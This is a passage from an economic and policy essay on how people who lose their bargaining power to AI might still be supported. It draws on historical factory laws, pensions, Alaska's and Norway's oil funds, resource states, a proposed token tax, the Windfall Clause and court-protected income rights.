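Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems can each do what their users want while the overall result is bad for people. For example, an AI that faithfully serves a firm's owner would look for ways to pay less tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that AI agents bargaining for workers don't solve the layoff problem, because much of the damage falls on firms outside the bargain. An agreement among firms doesn't fully solve it either. With the numbers used above, if six of the seven firms acted together, they would automate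 40% of their tasks instead of the best level of 35%, while the seventh would automate 65%. Each of the six would also gain by leaving the agreement.

AI advisers would probably help most by getting binding laws passed, such as a tax on automation or a guaranteed income, because laws also apply to firms that wouldn't restrain themselves voluntarily.

Developers might also train the AI systems that run firms to value people. Spending on people would put a firm at a disadvantage if it alone had such a system, but if every firm used models with the same values, they would all bear the same cost, much as under a sales rule. Only a few companies make the strongest models, so their training decisions could act as a standard across the economy. In *Agent Bazaar*, bankruptcies depended heavily on which model ran the firms.

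Firms choose which model to use, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are free to download. A model whose values lead it to spend a firm's money on people would need some advantage to stay popular. If it ran a firm for 1% less than its competitors could, the firm could spend 0.3% of its sales on people and still charge lower prices. This would last until a rival matched its efficiency without the spending.

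## Institutions that have supported people without bargaining power

Children in Britain's textile mills had no vote, and neither did most of their parents, but between 1802 and 1847 Parliament passed Factory Acts that cut their working hours. Some mill owners wanted these laws despite the cost, because the laws would bind their rivals too.

### Mill owners who asked for a law

The early factory acts achieved little. The 1802 act banned apprentices from working at night or for more than 12 hours a day, but according to UK Parliament's history of the period, nobody had the means to enforce it. The visitors who inspected the mills were often acquaintances of the owners. An 1831 act also lacked a means of enforcement. In 1833 Parliament introduced paid inspectors and limited children under 13 to eight hours of work a day.

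Some owners who obeyed the new law then petitioned Parliament about the "immoral competition" of mills that broke it, as Marx reports in *Capital Volume One*. Marx was hostile to mill owners, but he took much of his evidence from the inspectors' reports. In 1863, Wedgwood and 25 other pottery firms in Staffordshire asked for a law to cover their industry. They deplored the conditions in which children worked, but wrote that no agreement among manufacturers could end them.

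Cotton manufacturers in Blackburn tried such an agreement and shortened their hours for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The wealthier ones used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the others. The small manufacturers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for it.

Some owners may have had a more self-interested motive. Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued that owners of large steam-powered mills supported the 1833 act because it hurt water-powered mills more. Water mills stood idle when the river was low and later made up the lost time with very long days. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) finds this plausible but doubts that Marvel proved it.

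Many other owners fought the laws. *Creative accounting in the British Industrial Revolution* describes how some used their accounts to argue against a ten-hour day, which set back the campaign for it. After Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours in 1847, mills shuffled them between shifts so that inspectors couldn't tell how long anyone had worked. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in only one. A Stockport mill owner, sitting as a magistrate, acquitted a man who had used a shift system the owner had designed, and then introduced it in his own mill. In 1850 the workers gave up part of the ten-hour limit in exchange for fixed starting and finishing times, which an inspector could check with a clock.

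Workers also bore some of the cost. One group of men who had earned 10 shillings a week lost 1 shilling to a general wage cut and another 1 shilling and sixpence to the shorter hours. Many of them still preferred the shorter day, as did about 70% of the workers Horner and his staff interviewed.

The acts regulated production in Britain, so they didn't bind foreign mills. Belgium had no limits at all. The British cotton industry still had its best years in 1859 and 1860, more than a decade after the ten-hour law, although Britain's lead in machinery probably made the cost easier to bear. The preface to *A History Of Factory Legislation* argues that common rules stopped firms from competing by worsening working conditions, so they had to compete in other ways.

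The mills needed these children, which gave them an advantage that people without wages would not have. But the owners' reason for wanting a law doesn't depend on that need. A firm that already pays a tax to support people has the same reason to want its rivals to pay it.

### Pensioners and their votes

In most rich countries, retired people are the largest group living mainly on transfer income. Workers and their employers usually pay for state pensions through taxes on wages, and a parliament can cut these pensions.

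In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed reducing American pensions for people who retired early, and the Senate rejected the proposal 96 to 0. Two years later Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but so gradually that the full increase applies only to people born in 1960 or later. People who had already retired lost much less. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that older Americans wrote to politicians and voted to protect their pensions, and that poorer ones were especially active on this issue because they had more to lose.

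In 1980 the British government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with earnings and linked it only to prices. The pension kept its purchasing power but fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth over the next three decades. Since 2011 it has generally risen by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%. Pensioners' votes therefore protected the pension from outright cuts, but for thirty years they did not secure a share of the country's growth.

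Workers support pensions they don't yet receive because most of them expect to grow old. In an economy without wages, people on transfers might be a majority, with even more votes than pensioners have today, but the wage taxes that pay for today's pensions would be gone.

### Alaska's shrinking dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest this money but can't spend it without another amendment. Since 1982 it has used part of the fund's earnings to pay a yearly dividend to each eligible resident, including children, so nearly every voter receives one.

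A judgment of the state's supreme court, written by Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, sets out the formula:

1. Add up the net income of the last five fiscal years and take 21% of it.
2. Move half of the result into a dividend account.
3. Divide that by the number of eligible residents.

Dividends take 10.5% of the fund's income over five years, which is just over half of an average year's income. If the fund earned $3 billion in an average year and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $2,625.

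The state followed the formula until 2016, when low oil prices had left it with a budget deficit. The legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The court ruled that the constitution protects the money paid into the fund but not the income from it. The dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", Winfree wrote, in a passage quoted by the Anchorage Daily News (2017).

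The dividend formula is still in state law, but politicians now choose the amount paid. Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017) gives the figures for the year after the veto. For 2026, KYUK's *House committee OKs $3,800 dividend that would spend half of state savings* (2026) reports what the formula would have paid, and *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports what residents got.

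| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,000 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | More than $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2026 | About $3,800 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs |

The 2025 dividend, also $1,000, was the lowest since 1982 after inflation, according to the Juneau Empire.

Alaska cut the dividend to pay for other public spending. No company had moved away, and no rival state had undercut Alaska. The fund now pays for 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year, according to the Chilkat Valley News, so each dollar of dividend is a dollar less for schools or health care. The full 2026 dividend would have cost $2.4 billion, in a state whose unrestricted budget is usually $6–7 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider the dividend formula unaffordable.

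They could have raised taxes instead, since Alaska has no state income tax. Neal Foster, a Democratic legislator who voted for the full dividend, told KYUK that it was unfair to take money from poorer Alaskans while asking nothing of high earners or oil companies. In 2026 the payment was about $2,600 a person below the formula amount, or $10,400 for a family of four. That is about 20% of a $50,000 income and 2% of a $500,000 one.

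Voters still have some influence. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. But the constitution has protected the fund much better than elections have protected the dividend, which depends on a new vote every year. The fund had grown to $83 billion by 2025.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway saves its oil income in a much larger fund and pays no dividend. Money from the fund goes into the national budget, where it helps pay for pensions, hospitals and other public spending. Under a guideline from 2001, the government should on average spend no more of the fund than its expected return after inflation, so that the fund lasts. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the estimate of this return was initially 4% and has been 3% since the 2018 budget.

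Parliament could abandon the guideline at any time but has mostly kept to it. The 2026 budget proposed spending 579.4 billion kroner, or 2.8% of the fund. For 2027 the government proposed 608.4 billion, or 2.7%, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion, which hardly changes the percentage (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026).

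The rule has been easy to keep because the fund more than doubled in value between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026, so governments could spend far more each year without breaking the limit. The fund now pays for more than a quarter of the national budget. The IMF warned in 2025 that a large fall in the fund's value could force sudden spending cuts or drain the fund. Blöchliger, an economist at the OECD, reports a debate in Norway about adding a limit on total spending.

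The 2027 proposal would spend 2.7% of the fund, which implies that the fund is worth about 22,500 billion kroner. If falling share prices cut that value by a quarter, 3% of the remainder would be about 507 billion. The government would then be spending about 100 billion above the 3% guideline, or almost 5% of the 2026 budget outside the oil sector. The guideline allows it to adjust over several years, but pensioners and patients would eventually have to compete for a smaller sum, as Alaskans have.

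Norway's government still needs its citizens' work. Taxes from the non-oil economy were expected to bring in 1,560 billion kroner in 2026, more than three times the planned transfer from the country's oil fund.

### States that need little from their citizens

Some governments live almost entirely on oil or mineral revenue and can hire foreigners to do the work. They are the closest existing cases to a state that lives on taxes from AI-run firms. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses them as a warning and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free health care and schooling and many have secure government jobs.

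In Kuwait and Qatar, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work, but the oil income mainly supports citizens. Who gets a share therefore depends on citizenship and the rulers' fear of revolt, rather than on usefulness to the economy. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending, much of it on housing and jobs. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15% and stopped a cost-of-living allowance for state employees, who had no vote on either decision.

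Other rulers shared much less. Equatorial Guinea found large oil fields in the 1990s and for years had one of the highest average incomes in Africa, but much of its population stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. Botswana, by contrast, held its first democratic elections before it found diamonds, and its governments spent much of the income on schools, roads and clinics. It remains very unequal, but in 2002 it began offering free HIV treatment, years before most of its neighbors.

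Economists and political scientists disagree about whether natural resources themselves harm the countries that have them. Sachs and Warner found in 1995 that countries that relied more on resource exports in 1971 grew more slowly over the next two decades, and Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries were less democratic. But a badly run country may rely on oil because it never built other industries, so comparisons between countries can confuse cause and effect.

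Haber and Menaldo (2011) instead followed countries over time, some from 1800, and found that they did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil fields from foreign companies and started to receive most of the income. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) found that resources slowed growth mainly where institutions such as courts were weak.

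On this evidence, income that doesn't depend on citizens is most dangerous when it goes straight to a government they already can't control. Norway and Botswana had working elections before the money came. Rich democracies today also have working elections before the income from AI arrives, which is a reason for some optimism. But the resource states don't show what happens when citizens lose their economic value after the state has long needed them, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

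### Do governments compete to pay less?

An American state that supports poor families more generously than its neighbors might attract more of them, and taxpayers might leave. Until 1996 each state set its own cash benefit for poor families with children, although the federal government paid at least half the cost. Figlio, Kolpin and Reid found in 1999 that states tended to follow their neighbors' benefit changes, and responded more strongly to cuts than to increases.

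Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, a typical state's welfare benefit lost about half its value to inflation. Federal pensions, which Congress sets for the whole country and has linked to prices since 1975, kept their value. Competition between states can explain only part of this contrast. Families on welfare were also a small group who voted less than pensioners, and many voters disapproved of them. Craig Volden (2002) found that states rarely cut benefits deliberately, and mostly left them unchanged while prices rose and waited for their neighbors to raise theirs first. Berry, Fording and Hanson (2003) found little evidence of any race to the bottom.

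Comparisons between countries give a more hopeful result. Dani Rodrik found in 1998, using data on more than 100 countries, that those with more foreign trade had larger governments. He argued that people exposed to world markets want the state to insure them against bad years. Alesina and Wacziarg argued instead that small countries trade more and also spend more per person on things every state needs. Neither explanation suggests that trade forces governments to shrink.

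But a country that trades heavily can still find it hard to tax companies that can move. The average corporate tax rate in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to under 24% in the early 2020s, although revenue held up better than the rates because profits grew and governments closed some loopholes. Open economies paid for their large welfare states mostly with taxes on wages and purchases, which are much harder to move abroad.

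AI would threaten the first of these. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a state can raise from taxes on work, as a share of GDP:

L / (1 + εL)

Here L is labor's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings respond to the tax. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when labor gets 60% of income, but only 4.8% when labor gets 5%.

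### A tax on the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on purchases instead. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Under a token tax of 10%, a provider that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

Like a sales rule, the tax depends on where the customer is. A company that moved its data centers to a low-tax country would still owe the tax on everything it sold in Greece or Argentina. Countries without AI companies of their own would also get some revenue.

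However, it would not cover all competitors. A firm could download a model and run it on its own computers, where no provider would bill it for tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips to find such firms but acknowledge that the problem is unsolved. They would also exempt sellers with revenue below a threshold.

Irwin and colleagues deliberately leave a bigger gap by taxing only final consumption, so a business that bought AI services for its own operations would pay nothing. This avoids discouraging investment, but it exempts most of what an AI-run firm would buy. It also leaves firms with the same incentive to replace workers, although Irwin and colleagues present the tax as a way to remove it. And if households had less money to spend, they would buy fewer taxed services just when the state needed more revenue. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to the period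 in which people are still the main consumers.

Enforcement would start with cloud companies, which run the models and could check how many tokens a provider had sold. If the count were unreliable, the government would charge a standard rate for that kind of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. The first two methods need more research, so for now a government would have to rely on audits, which companies would resist because they expose trade secrets.

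Powerful countries could also block the tax. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax the revenue of digital companies, and Canada dropped such a tax in 2025 to restart trade talks. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries such as the EU could resist this pressure better. They also want the tax adopted early, while governments still depend on their citizens. But even if a token tax is well enforced, a later government could spend the money on something else, as Alaska did with much of its dividend.

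### Public ownership of AI companies

Norway collects oil profits through both taxes and ownership. In its 2026 budget, the government expected 302.5 billion kroner from taxes on oil companies and 254.9 billion from other oil income, mostly from the state's stakes in oil fields and in Equinor. Oil companies accept these terms because they can't move the fields, but an AI company facing similar terms could train its next model in another country.

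A public fund that buys shares around the world avoids this problem. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies and earns its part of their profits even if they move to another country. It also benefits whichever listed company succeeds, although it doesn't own shares in most companies that stay private.

Such a fund has to be enormous to replace wages. Norway's is the largest in the world, and its planned 2027 contribution is about 109,000 kroner per Norwegian, roughly a seventh of an average full-time wage. A country that began to buy shares only after AI had made them expensive would get less for its money.

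Public ownership also recreates the danger seen in resource states, and a government that depended on AI companies' profits for revenue might oppose rules that reduced those profits. A state could instead give each citizen shares that nobody can sell or seize, so that dividends never pass through the government's budget, a protection that Alaska's dividend lacked.

### Promises to share a windfall

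In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits. Profits of 1% of world output, for example, would be more than $1 trillion a year. The promise costs very little when a company makes it, since no company has ever earned so much.

This design deals fairly well with competition because it takes money only from economic rent. A company with thin margins owes nothing, so it doesn't fall behind rivals that never signed. For the same reason, the clause may never pay out. If the threshold were 1% of world output, ten companies that each earned 0.9% would owe nothing, and nor would any number of firms that competed their profits away owe anything. Moving abroad wouldn't end the obligation if courts in the new country enforced the contract, but the company might shift its profits to a subsidiary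 that hadn't signed.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a related promise in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the shares instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, reviewed the change and allowed it with conditions. The nonprofit's stake was worth over $100 billion, so the public may not have lost from the exchange. But the promise lasted only six years, and the people it was meant to benefit had no say in ending it.

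### Income as a legal right

Courts can protect people who have no political influence. Asylum seekers can't vote in Germany, and by 2012 parliament had not raised their benefits since 1993, although prices had gone up by more than 30%. That year the country's Constitutional Court ruled that human dignity requires a minimum income for everyone who lives in Germany, and ordered higher payments immediately. Parliament can't remove this protection by amending the constitution, because the constitution forbids any change to its guarantee of dignity.

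Latvia's Constitutional Court similarly struck down pension cuts in 2009, during a severe financial crisis. The state had cut pensions by 10% for most recipients and 70% for those who still worked, and it had to pay the money back.

Americans have no property right to their Social Security pensions. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1960 in the case of Ephram Nestor, who had paid into the system for 19 years. The government deported him in 1956 for having once belonged to the Communist Party, and then stopped his pension. Since then, most American pensioners have been able to protect their pensions by voting, but Nestor was not a citizen and could not vote.

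A legal right binds the state, so it holds regardless of which firms compete or where they are. But judges usually protect only a minimum and leave the details to parliament. In 2024 the German parliament raised asylum seekers' wait for full benefits from 18 months to 36. A government could also appoint friendlier judges or ignore a ruling, which would be easier if it no longer needed its citizens' taxes or cooperation.

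The state must also have the money to pay. In 2015 Greece's highest administrative court held that pension cuts from 2012 were unconstitutional, but because of the state's finances it refused to make the ruling retroactive for pensioners who had not already sued. A right to income would therefore be safer alongside a tax that firms can't avoid by moving, such as a tax on land or on domestic sales.
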